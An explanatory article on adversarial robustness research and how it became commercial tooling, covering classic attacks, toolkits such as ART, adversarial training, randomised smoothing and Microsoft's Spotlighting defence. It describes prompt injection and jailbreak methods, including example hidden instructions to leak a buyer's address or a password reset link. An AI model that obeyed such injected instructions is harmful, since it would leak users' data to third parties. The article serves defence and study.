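# How adversarial robustness research becomes part of commercial machine learning platforms

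## What does adversarial robustness research produce?

Adversarial robustness research is the study of how machine learning models fail when someone attacks them, and how to prevent those failures. A model learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. This gives attackers openings that ordinary software lacks, because they can tamper with the examples, the learned numbers inside the model and the inputs it receives in use. The field predates the current AI industry. In 2004 researchers demonstrated such attacks on the simple classifiers in spam filters, and in 2013 two groups independently found an effective way to fool neural networks.

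The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement and standards agency, publishes the closest thing the field has to a standard vocabulary. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) sort attacks by what the attacker wants, controls and knows. They counted more than 11,000 papers published in the field between 2021 and July 2024. Theirs is still the latest final edition, but Hamin and colleagues (2026) have proposed a successor in a draft of the same title, which is open for comment until December 18, 2026.

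### The four classic attacks

In an evasion attack, the attacker alters an input rather than the trained model. The altered input, called an adversarial example, often differs only slightly from the original, but the model gives a wrong output for it. In one well-known demonstration, researchers stuck black and white stickers on road signs and a sign classifier misread them. Real attackers seem to use cruder methods. Vassilev and colleagues describe a case in which researchers examined 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing-page detector had marked as uncertain and found 100 adversarial examples. The people behind those pages had cropped, masked or blurred images, and none appeared to have used the optimisation methods that dominate the research literature.

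Poisoning happens earlier, during training. The attacker inserts or changes training examples, or tampers with the model directly. Some attackers plant a backdoor, so that the model behaves normally until an input contains a chosen trigger. Poisoning is hard because it requires some control over training, but the public has some of that control when a system keeps learning from them. Microsoft released the chatbot Tay on Twitter in 2016 and took it down in less than 24 hours, after users taught it to misbehave.

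The other two attacks take information out of a model. In extraction, the attacker sends a model many queries and uses the answers to build a copy. Queries alone can't produce an exact copy, so the attacker aims for a model that performs about as well on the same task. Attackers often use the copy to rehearse other attacks in private. In inference, the attacker learns about the training data. In the simplest form, the attacker finds out whether a particular record was in the training set, which is already a breach of privacy if the set consists of patients with a rare disease. Vassilev and colleagues classify both extraction and inference as privacy attacks. They also list a few attacks that fit none of the four types, such as inputs designed to make a model slow and expensive to run.

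An attacker's knowledge matters as much as their goal. A white-box attacker knows everything about the model, including its internal numbers. A black-box attacker can only send inputs and read outputs, as any paying user of a cloud service can. Even with this limited access, recent methods for evading classifiers typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. An adaptive attacker also knows which defence is in place and adjusts to it. Most disputes over whether a defence works are about whether its inventors tested it against an adaptive attacker.

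### Why small changes work

A linear classifier shows the mechanism of evasion with nothing but arithmetic. It multiplies each feature of the input (each number that describes it) by a weight, adds up the results, and decides by whether the total is above or below zero. Suppose it has 1,000 features, each with a weight of 0.01, and that some input scores 0.8. The attacker may change each feature by at most 0.1. The worst direction is down, for every feature at once. Each change lowers the score by 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001, which is negligible, but there are 1,000 of them:

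$$0.8 - 1000 \times 0.01 \times 0.1 = 0.8 - 1.0 = -0.2$$

The decision flips, whereas random noise of the same size would do almost nothing. If a coin toss decided whether each feature went up or down by 0.1, most of the changes would cancel and the score would typically move by about 0.03. With only ten such features, even the worst-case change would move the score by 0.01. The attack is therefore strong because it coordinates changes across many features, and a photograph has far more than 1,000.

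Goodfellow and colleagues put forward this explanation, and by the time of *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) it was the generally accepted one, though rival accounts existed. Neural networks are not linear, but the hypothesis in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) was that they are close enough to linear for the same trick to work. The resulting attack, the fast gradient sign method, replaces the weights with the gradient, which tells the attacker how the model's error would change if each feature rose a little:

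$$x^{*} = x + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(f_\theta(x), y)\right)$$

Here $x$ is the input, $y$ its correct label, $f_\theta$ the model with its internal numbers $\theta$, and $L$ the loss, a measure of how wrong the model's answer is. The attacker moves every feature by the same small amount $\varepsilon$ in whichever direction increases the loss. One network in the 2014 experiments misclassified 89.4% of the inputs made this way, with an average confidence of 97.6%. Confidence this high makes it hard to catch bad inputs by looking for low-confidence answers.

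### Training against the attack, and proving it fails

The most direct defence is to attack the model while training it. Adversarial training looks for the $\theta$ that solves

$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[ \max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} L\left(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\right) \right]$$

For each training example $x$ with correct label $y$, the inner step of the formula finds the change $\delta$, no larger than $\varepsilon$, that most increases the model's loss. The outer step adjusts the model to minimise the average of these worst-case losses over the training data. For the linear classifier above, the inner step can be solved exactly by shifting every feature by $\varepsilon$ in the direction that increases the loss. For a neural network, finding the exact worst case takes too much computation, so the trainer runs an attack and uses whatever change it finds. The quality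 of the defence therefore depends on the quality of the attack, and Vassilev and colleagues note that stronger attacks during training produce more resilient models, though they require more computation and usually reduce accuracy on ordinary inputs.

Certified robustness is a mathematical guarantee that no change to the input within a stated size alters the model's output. In the linear example, a shift of less than 0.08 per feature moves the score by less than 0.8, so no such shift can flip the decision. Proving such a guarantee for larger networks requires more complex methods.

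Both ideas depend on a set of allowed changes with a size limit. This is reasonable for images, where a tiny change in brightness leaves the picture looking the same to a person, but it works badly for text. Words are discrete, and changing one can reverse the meaning of a sentence, while a complete rewrite can preserve it. There is no obvious limit $\varepsilon$ for a prompt, which is a large part of why defences for language models look so different from those in the early papers.

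### Jailbreaks and indirect prompt injection

Large language models generate text, and many also follow instructions, look things up and operate other software. The classic attacks still apply to them, but companies worry most about two newer ones. In a jailbreak, a user's prompt gets the model to break its rules, for instance by producing content that its developer trained it to refuse. In an indirect prompt injection, the model obeys instructions in outside content, such as a web page or an email, as if its user had given them.

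In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker, and the harm falls on the developer or the public. In indirect injection, the attacker is a third party who may never use the application, and the attack often harms the user. The techniques overlap, but a company that needs to defend against one attack may have little reason to defend against the other. An internal tool for ten trusted employees hardly needs protection from jailbreaks, but it badly needs protection from injection if it reads email from strangers.

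Vassilev and colleagues trace many of these weaknesses to a single design fact: a language model receives its instructions and its data through the same channel. They compare it to the flaw behind SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which a database runs commands that a visitor typed into a form. The consequences grow when the model is an agent, meaning that it can take actions with tools as well as write replies. NIST (2026) accordingly presented the new draft as focused on attacks on agentic systems, with a separate index for them. (The draft speaks of "SI", for super intelligence, where the 2025 edition has "AI".)

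### Attacks, defences, measurements and guarantees

Research on all this yields four kinds of output, and they lend themselves to different products.

An attack can be turned into a test, sometimes very easily. The *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016) documents the fast gradient sign method as a function, attacks.fgsm(), with $\varepsilon$ as a setting, so an engineer could run the method on a model without being able to derive it. Garak and PyRIT, two open-source tools, provide similar tests for language models. When an organisation attacks its own system in this way, by hand or automatically, the practice is called red teaming. Attacks are in one respect the most dependable thing the field produces, because a successful attack shows directly that the model gave a wrong output, although a failed attack proves much less.

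Defences can become either a hardened model or a guardrail. Hardening means changing the model itself, through adversarial training or a later related method, so only someone who can train the model can do it. A guardrail is a separate component that screens a model's inputs or outputs and blocks or flags some of them. Anyone who handles traffic between user and model can add one, including a company that has never trained a large model. That makes guardrails much easier to sell. But published defences have a poor record against adaptive attackers. Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten methods for detecting adversarial examples, and Tramèr and colleagues later got around thirteen further defences by tailoring an attack to each. Guardrails built on language models share some of this weakness, since they can be vulnerable to attack themselves and may fail on the same inputs as the model they protect.

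Researchers summarize their measurements as scores. The most basic is the attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that achieve their aim. Evaluating a guardrail requires at least two scores: recall, the share of attacks it catches, and the false positive rate, the share of harmless inputs it wrongly flags. Either alone is close to meaningless, because a guardrail that blocks everything has perfect recall. A third score, precision, is the share of flagged inputs that are real attacks, and it depends heavily on how rare attacks are. If one message in 1,000 is an attack, a guardrail with perfect recall and a false positive rate of 1% flags about ten harmless messages for every attack it catches.

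Researchers publish benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks for comparing systems. HarmBench and JailbreakBench cover jailbreaks, and AgentDojo covers injections against agents. Vassilev and colleagues write that results from different papers often can't be compared, and that current evaluations may underestimate what an attacker with more time, resources or luck could do. New attacks also appear after a system is tested, so its score should be reported with the date of the test.

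Guarantees are the rarest output and the hardest to turn into a product. The natural product would be a certified model, but widely used learning algorithms lack the kind of security proofs that cryptographers rely on. Some existing proofs instead set limits on what defences can achieve. In June, NIST (2026) announced a proof that extends the logic of Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems to AI, and presented it as support for continuously monitoring and updating AI systems. If that is the right conclusion, the research supports selling monitoring and updates by subscription more than it supports selling certified models.

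The design of the surrounding software can provide a more limited kind of guarantee. Adversarial training and most guardrails are probabilistic defences, which lower the chance that an attack succeeds. Permissions enforced by ordinary code can be deterministic, meaning that they rule out a particular attack, for example by giving the model no means of carrying it out.

### Who can act on a single request

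Four parties usually contribute to an AI application. The model developer trains the model. The cloud provider hosts it and sells access, often with safety features attached. The security vendor sells tests and guardrails that work across models. The customer is the business that builds an application with the model, and the person who types into that application is the user. One company can hold several of these roles, and the largest ones do. Security vendors also help define the field's vocabulary. Two of the 2025 taxonomy's six authors (Vassilev and colleagues) worked at Cisco, which describes the update as a partnership of NIST, the UK AI Security Institute and Robust Intelligence, a security company that is now part of Cisco.

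Suppose a furniture retailer runs a support chatbot on a hosted language model. A user writes that her table arrived scratched and asks for a refund. To answer, the application fetches her order, the returns policy and the product page, which an outside seller wrote. The seller has hidden an instruction in that page to send the buyer's home address to an outside website.

The model developer, working months before the message arrived, may have trained the model to refuse harmful requests and to give the retailer's instructions more weight than text from a web page. The retailer cannot redo that training, and the developer knows nothing about this retailer's sellers. Before launch, the retailer or a security vendor could also have tested the chatbot against known injections to see which got through.

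When the message arrives, a guardrail from the cloud provider or the vendor can screen it for jailbreaks. It should find nothing, because the message is harmless. A false positive would leave the customer with a scratched table and no answer. The attack enters at the next step, when the retailer's code combines the system prompt (the retailer's standing instructions to the model) with the message and the fetched documents, including the product page. A guardrail that checks only what users type doesn't check the page. Whether the page is screened depends on whether the retailer's developers sent it for screening and marked it as untrusted text.

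If the guardrail misses the instruction and the model follows it, the model still cannot send anything on its own. It can only request a tool, and the retailer's code controls whether that tool runs. If the chatbot's tools can only read this user's order and open a refund case, none of them can send the address. Limiting the tools is the only step in the chain where the retailer can rule out an outcome rather than make it less likely, and it needs no machine learning. The data could also leak through the reply to the user, so a second guardrail, or a plain filter in the retailer's code, can check the reply before it appears on the screen.

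After an attack, there are logs, and the retailer can remove the seller. The cloud provider sees traffic from many customers and may notice the same hidden text elsewhere, and the vendor can add that text to next month's tests. It is not settled who must do any of this. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) drew more than 400 participants in May, and the agency's list of future work still includes clarifying the responsibilities of model developers, deployers and users when something goes wrong.

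## What became of the first toolkits, built for classifiers?

IBM put the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), a free Python library of attacks and defences, on GitHub on April 17, 2018. In the announcement, Muppidi (2018) argued that security teams and developers could get ahead of attackers only by defending together. IBM built the library for classifiers, which take an input and return a label, and at first focused mostly on image classifiers.

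An engineer using ART wraps a trained model in a standard interface, which lets the library's attacks and defences work with models from many machine learning frameworks. She can run an attack, see how far the model's accuracy falls, add a defence and run the attack again. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018) describes how to stack several defences on one model, such as adversarial training, a step that cleans up inputs before they reach the model, and a detector for suspicious inputs once the model is in use.

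A few months after the launch, IBM added a defence against backdoors to ART. Suppose an attacker adds photographs of stop signs with a yellow sticky note to the training data and labels them as speed limit signs. The trained network classifies ordinary signs correctly but mistakes any stop sign with a note for a speed limit sign. The defence runs the training images through the network and clusters them by the internal activity they produce. The doctored images tend to form a separate cluster because the network labels them "speed limit" for a different reason than it does real speed limit signs. IBM Research's *The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v0.3.0* reported good results against known backdoor attacks, but conceded that adaptive attackers can efficiently bypass deployed defences and named coping with them as a key next step.

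Version 1.0 of IBM's toolbox, released in 2019, was the first aimed directly at businesses. Companies often keep their data in tables, such as loan applications with one row per applicant, and often analyse it with older kinds of model than neural networks. IBM Research's *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox* describes support for both as especially helpful to enterprise users. Version 1.4, released a year later, covered all four classic attacks and added tools for inference attacks because privacy regulation had made companies worry about them. IBM's researchers tested these tools on a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees. Two privacy defences made it harder to tell whose records were in the training data. At the defences' stronger settings, the model still classified 79% and 81% of test records correctly, and the researchers called the loss of accuracy minimal.

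In July 2020 IBM moved ART to the Linux Foundation's AI arm, then called LF AI. LF AI (2020) announced ART that September together with two other IBM toolkits, AI Fairness 360 for detecting bias and AI Explainability 360 for interpreting models.

### What IBM's customers received

ART reached paying customers by one well-documented but modest route. In May 2020, IBM announced Open Source Management, an add-on for its data and AI platform, Cloud Pak for Data. Todd Moore, IBM's vice president for open technology, described the service as a curated list of 800 open-source packages. Data scientists could look up ART there, read a summary and a report on known vulnerabilities, and request the package for a project, then use it once someone approved the request.

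The customer was paying for control over which open-source software employees used. The attacks and defences were code that anyone could download for free, and data scientists still had to write the code to apply them to a model. Moore's description doesn't suggest that the platform tested or hardened models by itself. IBM soon withdrew Open Source Management, listing it as deprecated in the notes for version 3.5 of the platform and saying that customers can't deploy it on that version.

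There is little evidence that ART also ran inside Watson OpenScale, IBM's product for monitoring models in use. When IBM donated the three toolkits, Moore linked OpenScale to addressing bias and explaining models, and mentioned ART only as something IBM was open-sourcing. Bloor Research (2020), an analyst firm, likewise listed ART as a separate open-source product that IBM "also makes available". A much later product page, IBM's *Watson OpenScale on Cloud Pak for Data*, covers bias, drift (the decay of a model as the world changes), quality and explanation, but doesn't mention attacks. IBM could have reused some of ART's code without advertising it, but these descriptions gave customers no reason to think that OpenScale tested for adversarial examples.

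Two of the three toolkits that IBM gave away together had counterparts in a monitoring product, but the robustness toolkit apparently did not. IBM Research's *Preparing deep learning for the real world* compares AI models to cars, which are crash-tested and certified for safety before anyone drives them, and describes methods that would allow "model hardening as a service". These included inspecting a trained network for weaknesses, removing tampering from it and strengthening it. But the article ends by inviting businesses to use the open-source ART, which suggests IBM was not selling such a service. IBM's later products for language models, including guardrails built partly by the same researchers, address different attacks. Even the "adversarial robustness" score in its governance software measures how well a model refuses jailbreaks and prompt injections, according to IBM's *Adversarial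 robustness evaluation metric*.

### GARD and the military version

The US military was a more committed customer. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, set up a programme called Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD) because existing defences protected only against specific attacks chosen in advance (DARPA, 2019). Matt Turek, a DARPA official, later described the kind of attack that worried the agency, such as a sticker that makes a classifier mistake a tank for a school bus. DARPA paid IBM to maintain and extend the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), an IBM manager told VentureBeat when the library added support for models on Hugging Face, a popular model-sharing site.

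Much of GARD's public output was tools for testing defences. In December 2021, DARPA (2021) released a testbed called Armory, which takes most of its attacks from ART and runs them against a defence in repeatable scenarios. DARPA also released APRICOT, a dataset for studying physical patches that fool object detectors, and a collection of deliberately broken defences from Google. Each of these "test dummies" uses a common idea that doesn't work, and researchers can practise finding out why. Bruce Draper, who ran the programme, modelled this openness on cryptography, where technology improves because anyone may attack it.

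By March 2024 GARD was winding down. DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024) reported that DARPA had handed some of the tools to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office, which could adapt them for military use. The Pentagon requested $10 million for the programme in fiscal 2024 and nothing for 2025.

IBM then worked with that office on the Hardened Extension of ART (HEART), which concentrates on defence uses such as drones and surveillance, according to *Adversarial AI Testing & Evaluation*. JATIC, the Pentagon office's programme for AI testing tools, describes HEART in *Introduction to HEART* as a small selection of ART's methods with guides, examples, user support and an application for people who write little code. HEART is roughly what one would expect from a commercial edition of ART, except that it is open source and its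 intended customer is a defence ministry. It is mainly for testing models, so those that fail still have to be repaired separately.

In 2026, ART is probably best described as a finished library that gets little attention but that a few people still maintain. Its latest listed release, 1.20.1, dates from July 7, 2025, according to pepy.tech's *adversarial-robustness-toolbox*, a page of download statistics. The previous release added support for newer versions of YOLO, a family of object detectors, according to NewReleases' *github Trusted-AI/adversarial-robustness-toolbox 1.20.0*, so the work was still about vision. Trackers disagree about the project's status. Beam's *Is Trusted-AI/adversarial-robustness-toolbox still actively maintained?* (2026) dated the last change to November 2025 and classed ART as "dying", while OpenTrain, checking in June, found activity as late as December 12, 2025.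 The Linux Foundation's dashboard, *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox*, labels the project active but gives it a health score of 43 out of 65, with three active maintainers and a median response time of 30 days. People still use ART. The pepy.tech page shows about 27,700 downloads in 30 days, though that figure includes automated systems that fetch the package again for every test.

### Counterfit and CleverHans

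Microsoft built its toolkit, Counterfit, for security staff, who know how to attack software but may know little about machine learning. It released the tool in May 2021, as Redmond Magazine's *Microsoft Releases Open Source 'Counterfit' Tool for Attacking AI Systems* (2021) reported. Microsoft had found that 25 of the 28 organisations it surveyed lacked the right tools for securing their AI systems. Counterfit put a command line, automation and logging on top of ART and of TextAttack, a similar library for text, and added few attacks of its own. Its commands resembled those of hacking tools that security staff already knew. Microsoft's red team routinely used it against the company's production AI services.

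Microsoft's customers therefore benefited from ART's attacks indirectly, whenever the red team found a flaw and an engineer fixed it. They could also run *Counterfit* themselves. Its instructions include a button that sets it up on Azure, Microsoft's cloud, in five to eight minutes. The software is free, but customers pay for ordinary storage and computing. Microsoft seems to have stopped developing it fairly soon. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects, recorded its last update in October 2023.

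CleverHans is older than both and had a more academic purpose. Researchers were reporting how well their models resisted attack, but each group wrote its own version of the attacks, so a good score could mean either a robust model or a weak attack. The *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* offers standard versions of the attacks, and of adversarial training, to make such scores comparable. This helped researchers but gave cloud providers nothing obvious to sell. The same index, Ecosyste.ms, shows that CleverHans was last updated in April 2024.

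### What adversarial training costs

All three projects made attacks easy to run, and ART and CleverHans also included adversarial training, which IBM in 2018 called the state-of-the-art way to make a network less vulnerable to adversarial examples. Although free code for adversarial training has been available for a decade, cloud platforms rarely offered it as an option that customers could switch on. The arithmetic of adversarial training explains much of this.

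In ordinary training, each update takes one pass forward through the network to compute the loss and one pass backward to compute how the loss depends on the model's internal numbers. Adversarial training first has to find a damaging change to the input. A common method, projected gradient descent, is the fast gradient sign method repeated in small steps, with the total change kept inside the limit $\varepsilon$. Every step needs its own forward and backward pass. With $K$ steps, the cost of an update relative to ordinary training is about

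$$K + 1 = 7 + 1 = 8$$

for the usual choice of seven. A training run that would cost $10,000 costs about $80,000, and a team that trains a model twenty times before it is satisfied pays the difference twenty times.

Once trained, the hardened model is no slower, but it usually classifies ordinary inputs less accurately. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Madry and colleagues (2018) measured this on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories. They let the attacker change each colour value by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255.

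| Training | Accuracy on ordinary images | Accuracy under strong attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 3.5% |
| Adversarial, seven steps | 87.3% | 45.8% |

The network trained against the seven-step attack makes more than twice as many mistakes on ordinary images as a normally trained one, and the attack still fools it more than half the time. Training against a one-step attack is a poor way to save computation. A network trained only against the fast gradient sign method resisted that method almost perfectly, but its accuracy was 0.0% under the stronger attack.

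Hardening lowers accuracy by 7.9 points on ordinary images and raises it by 42.3 points on attacked ones. If all mistakes are equally harmful, hardening is worthwhile only when attacks make up more than 7.9 / (7.9 + 42.3), or about 16%, of all inputs. Few services are attacked anywhere near that often. If one input in 1,000 is an attack, being fooled by it has to do nearly 190 times as much harm as an ordinary mistake for hardening to be worthwhile. That could well be true of a system that might mistake a tank for a school bus, but it is hard to believe of software that sorts holiday photographs. A cloud provider sells the same service to both kinds of customer.

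These figures are old, and results have improved since. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson and colleagues (2024) reached about 74% accuracy under attack on the same photographs. Much of the progress came from larger networks and many synthetic training images, which raised computing costs further.

A platform also can't choose one $\varepsilon$ for everyone. In a table of loan applications, an applicant might understate her debts by thousands of dollars but have no way to alter the age of her bank account. A sensible defence would have to be based on which columns an attacker controls and by how much, and the bank knows that better than its cloud provider does. The defence then protects against the attack the bank described and perhaps little else. DARPA's *GARD* describes the same limitation in defences generally, which tend to work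 only against particular attacks.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing avoids part of this problem because it provides certified robustness, which holds even against attacks nobody has invented yet. It makes many copies of an image, adds different random noise to each, runs them all through an ordinary classifier and returns the most common answer.

This works because the noise blurs the difference between an image and a slightly altered version of it. The noisy copies of the two images are nearly the same collection of pictures, so the votes on them can't differ much, however cleverly the attacker chose the alteration. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved exactly how far the guarantee extends:

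$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the strength of the noise, $p_A$ the probability that the classifier gives the winning label to a noisy copy, and $p_B$ the probability that it gives the runner-up. The function $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. $R$ is the certified radius: no change to the image smaller than this can alter the system's answer. With $\sigma = 0.25$, $p_A = 0.9$ and $p_B = 0.1$, the two values of $\Phi^{-1}$ are about 1.28 and −1.28, so

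$$R = 0.125 \times (1.28 + 1.28) \approx 0.32$$

An attacker who moves the image a distance $r$ can reduce the winner's share of the vote to no lower than $\Phi(1.28 - r/\sigma)$. At $r = 0.32$ the expression in brackets is zero, so the winner's share can fall to 50% and the runner-up's can rise to 50%, producing a tie. The winner stays ahead after any smaller change.

The radius is smaller than it sounds. It measures straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, with each colour value on a scale from 0 to 1. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 of these values. A change of 0.32 spread evenly across them moves each by about a fifth of one brightness level out of 255. If the same change is confined to a patch of ten by ten pixels and spread evenly there, each value moves by fewer than five levels. A visible sticker changes the values by far more,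 so the guarantee does not cover the stickers on road signs that made the field famous. More noise would widen the radius, but it would also make the pictures harder to recognise and lower $p_A$.

The number of calls also matters, because nobody knows $p_A$ exactly and the system has to estimate it from a sample of votes. To be safe, it uses the lowest value consistent with the sample at some level of confidence, commonly 99.9%, and counts all the remaining probability towards the runner-up. The table shows the results when 90% of the noisy copies get the winning label, again with $\sigma = 0.25$. The last column assumes, for illustration, that classifying 1,000 images costs $1.

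| Model calls for one answer | Safe estimate of $p_A$ | Certified radius | Cost of one answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no smoothing) | none | none | $0.001 |
| 100 | 0.78 | 0.19 | $0.10 |
| 1,000 | 0.87 | 0.28 | $1 |
| 100,000 | 0.90 | 0.32 | $100 |

To certify each answer by smoothing, Cohen and colleagues called the classifier 100 times to pick the likely top class, then another 100,000 times to compute the certificate. Adversarial training makes each training run take about eight times as much computation. Smoothing increases computation by a much larger factor, and does so for every certified answer as long as the service runs.

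### Smoothing commercial vision services

Ordinary classifiers perform poorly on noisy images. Cohen and colleagues got around this by training theirs on such images, but a customer of a cloud service can't retrain the service's classifier. *Denoised Smoothing* (2020), by Salman and colleagues, instead places a second network, a denoiser, in front of the classifier to clean each noisy copy. The method then counts the votes as before. The proof still holds because it treats the denoiser and classifier as one model and makes no assumptions about what happens inside it.

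Salman and colleagues tried smoothing with a denoiser on four commercial services, Azure Computer Vision, Google Cloud Vision, AWS Rekognition and Clarifai. Like any other customer, they could only send images and read the labels. Earlier researchers had shown that attacks worked on Google's service. Salman and colleagues obtained certified guarantees for all four, which they believed to be the first for any online classifier, and compared the results with smoothing alone. They suggested that providers could offer robust versions of their services without changing the classifiers they had already trained.

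No provider is known to have adopted the method, although some of the researchers worked at Microsoft, which owned one of the four services. The method removed the need to retrain the classifier, which had been the best technical excuse for not offering a defence, but each certified answer still required many calls. A provider could reduce the cost by taking a vote over a few dozen noisy copies of the image and skipping the certificate. This defence would be probabilistic and would still cost dozens of times as much per image as the ordinary service, and many customers may not have needed a robust classifier.

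## How did a Microsoft paper on prompt injection become an Azure feature?

Adversarial training and smoothing required too much computation for most cloud services, but Spotlighting, a defence against indirect prompt injection, requires little. Microsoft published the research and sells the product, so the path from one to the other is unusually easy to trace. Hines, Lopez and four colleagues, all at Microsoft, described the method in March 2024 in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*. A developer can adopt Spotlighting by changing how an application prepares its prompts, without training a model or having access to its internals.

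A language model receives instructions and data through the same channel, so it can't reliably detect where a pasted web page begins and ends. Spotlighting alters the pasted text to distinguish it from the text around it. It also adds a description of the alteration to the system prompt, with an instruction not to follow any commands in the altered text.

### Three ways to mark a document

If the page contained only the sentence "This table seats six," each of Spotlighting's three modes would send the model a different version of it.

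| Mode | What the model receives | What the system prompt explains |
|---|---|---|
| Delimiting | `<<This table seats six.>>` | The document lies between these symbols |
| Datamarking | `This^table^seats^six.` | The document has this symbol between its words |
| Encoding | `VGhpcyB0YWJsZSBzZWF0cyBzaXgu` | The document is in base64 |

Delimiting marks only the start and end of the document. Datamarking repeats the mark throughout the text, so a hidden instruction in the middle of a long page carries it too. Encoding goes further and rewrites the document in another notation, such as base64, a standard way of writing data with 64 common characters. Base64 turns every three bytes into four characters, so the 21 characters of the sentence became 28. Capable language models can read base64 directly, including any hidden instruction, but only the document's text reaches them in that form.

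The caret in the example is just for show. Hines and colleagues suggest a character that ordinary text should never contain, or a marker that the application picks at random for each request. With $N$ suitable symbols and a marker $k$ symbols long, an attacker who tries to guess it succeeds with probability

$$\frac{1}{N^k} = \frac{1}{20^5} = \frac{1}{3{,}200{,}000}$$

for 20 symbols and a length of five. This makes the marker very hard to forge. It doesn't stop the model from obeying an instruction that carries the correct mark, and whether models do so is something only experiments can show.

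### The experiments

Hines and colleagues tested three OpenAI models: text-davinci-003 and the June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. They generated 1,000 documents, each containing an instruction to forget the task and reply with a single keyword. The models had to summarise the documents or answer questions about them. An attack counted as successful only if the model returned the keyword and nothing useful.

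Simply warning GPT-3.5 Turbo about such instructions made almost no difference. Adding delimiters to the warning cut the attack success rate by about half, from around 60%. Datamarking and encoding did much better. (Dashes mark combinations for which the paper states no figure.)

| Defence and task | GPT-3.5 Turbo | text-davinci-003 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence, summarising | 50–60% | 40% | – |
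| Datamarking, summarising | 3.1% | 0.0% | – |
| Datamarking, answering questions | 8.0% | 0.0% | 1.0% |
| Encoding, summarising | 0.0% | – | – |
| Encoding, answering questions | 1.8% | – | – |

They then used four standard benchmarks to check whether the alterations made the models worse at ordinary work. Two test whether a model can answer questions about a passage, one whether it can tell which meaning of a word a sentence uses, and one whether it can tell a favourable film review from an unfavourable one. Datamarking did not lower GPT-3.5 Turbo's scores on any of them, but encoding lowered them badly, because GPT-3.5 Turbo could not decode base64 as accurately as GPT-4. With encoding, GPT-4 did about as well as before on most of the benchmarks.

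The paper's main result is that attack success fell from over 50% to below 2%, with minimal effect on ordinary tasks. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, no single mode achieved both. Encoding brought the rate below 2% on both tasks used to test attacks, but it made the model worse at ordinary tasks. Datamarking avoided that harm but let 8% of attacks through when the model was answering questions. The claim fits GPT-4 better, although attacks already tended to succeed least often on GPT-4 without any defense. Hines and colleagues recommend at least datamarking for every application, and encoding for the most capable models, provided that developers test its effect on their own tasks.

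Even 1% is a lot if the attacker can keep trying. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance that at least one of $n$ attempts succeeds is

$$1 - (1 - p)^n = 1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 63\%$$

for 100 emails at 1% each. Real attempts are not independent, since a model that ignores one email will probably ignore a near copy, so the true figure could be much lower. It could also be higher if the attacker learns from the failures.

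The scoring rule also misses some attacks that would harm a victim. If a model wrote a proper summary and also mentioned the keyword, the attack counted as a failure. That is reasonable when the model is only pointing out a strange instruction, but many attackers would want the summary to look normal. Zarfati (2024), in *Azure AI announces Prompt Shields for Jailbreak and Indirect prompt injection attacks*, describes an email that tells an assistant to find a password reset link, send it to the attacker and not mention it. An assistant that leaked the link and wrote a perfect summary would not have counted as fully overtaken. Hines and colleagues report the same trends under a looser measure, which counts any sign that the attack affected the reply.

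### An attacker who didn't know about the defence

Hines and colleagues tested every defence against the same 1,000 documents, which were all variations on one simple attack. They did not test an adaptive attacker, who would have rewritten the attacks after seeing how Spotlighting worked.

The Microsoft researchers write that defenders must assume the whole system prompt has leaked, so they advise against delimiting, which an attacker who knows the prompt can easily get around. They propose improving basic datamarking by putting random markers in random places, and warn that some encodings are much safer than others. Their reasoning is sensible, but they give no measurements to support it, and they didn't test their defences against people who were adapting their attacks. Microsoft later held a public contest that did this, LLMail-Inject, in which more than 800 participants produced over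 370,000 prompts to get past prompt injection defences.

The researchers also tried putting a few examples of attacks and correct replies into the system prompt, and attack success on GPT-3.5 Turbo fell below 5%. They were more suspicious of this result because the examples resembled the attacks in the test, so the model might have learned to recognise that kind of attack. They expected Spotlighting to generalise better because it marks where text came from, whatever the text contains.

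The Microsoft researchers also admit that they don't clearly understand why Spotlighting works. Their best analogy is the old telephone network, which sent control tones down the same wire as callers' voices. Using different frequencies kept voices from triggering the controls by accident, but people who could imitate the tones still made free calls. In this analogy, Spotlighting corresponds to the different frequencies, because it marks data differently from instructions but sends both to the model in the same input. Telephone companies eventually moved the control signals to a separate channel, but current language models have no straightforward equivalent.

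### A product and a piece of advice

On March 28, 2024, in the same month as the paper, Microsoft launched Prompt Shields in public preview. Zarfati, one of the paper's six authors, wrote the announcement. Prompt Shields is a guardrail that customers can use through Azure OpenAI Service, which hosts OpenAI's models, or Azure AI Content Safety, which screens text and images. It grew out of a jailbreak detection feature that had been in preview since November 2023, and added detection of indirect injections.

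Spotlighting appeared in the same announcement, but only as a prompting technique. Zarfati explained delimiting and datamarking and left customers to add them to their own prompts. He did not mention encoding, the mode that worked best against attacks in the paper.

Prompt Shields is a classifier that Microsoft trained on known injection techniques in several languages and continually updates to cover new ones. It reads a prompt or document and reports whether it has found an attack, so the application can block the request. Spotlighting instead sends every document to the model, harmless or not, and tries to make the model less likely to follow any instructions in it.

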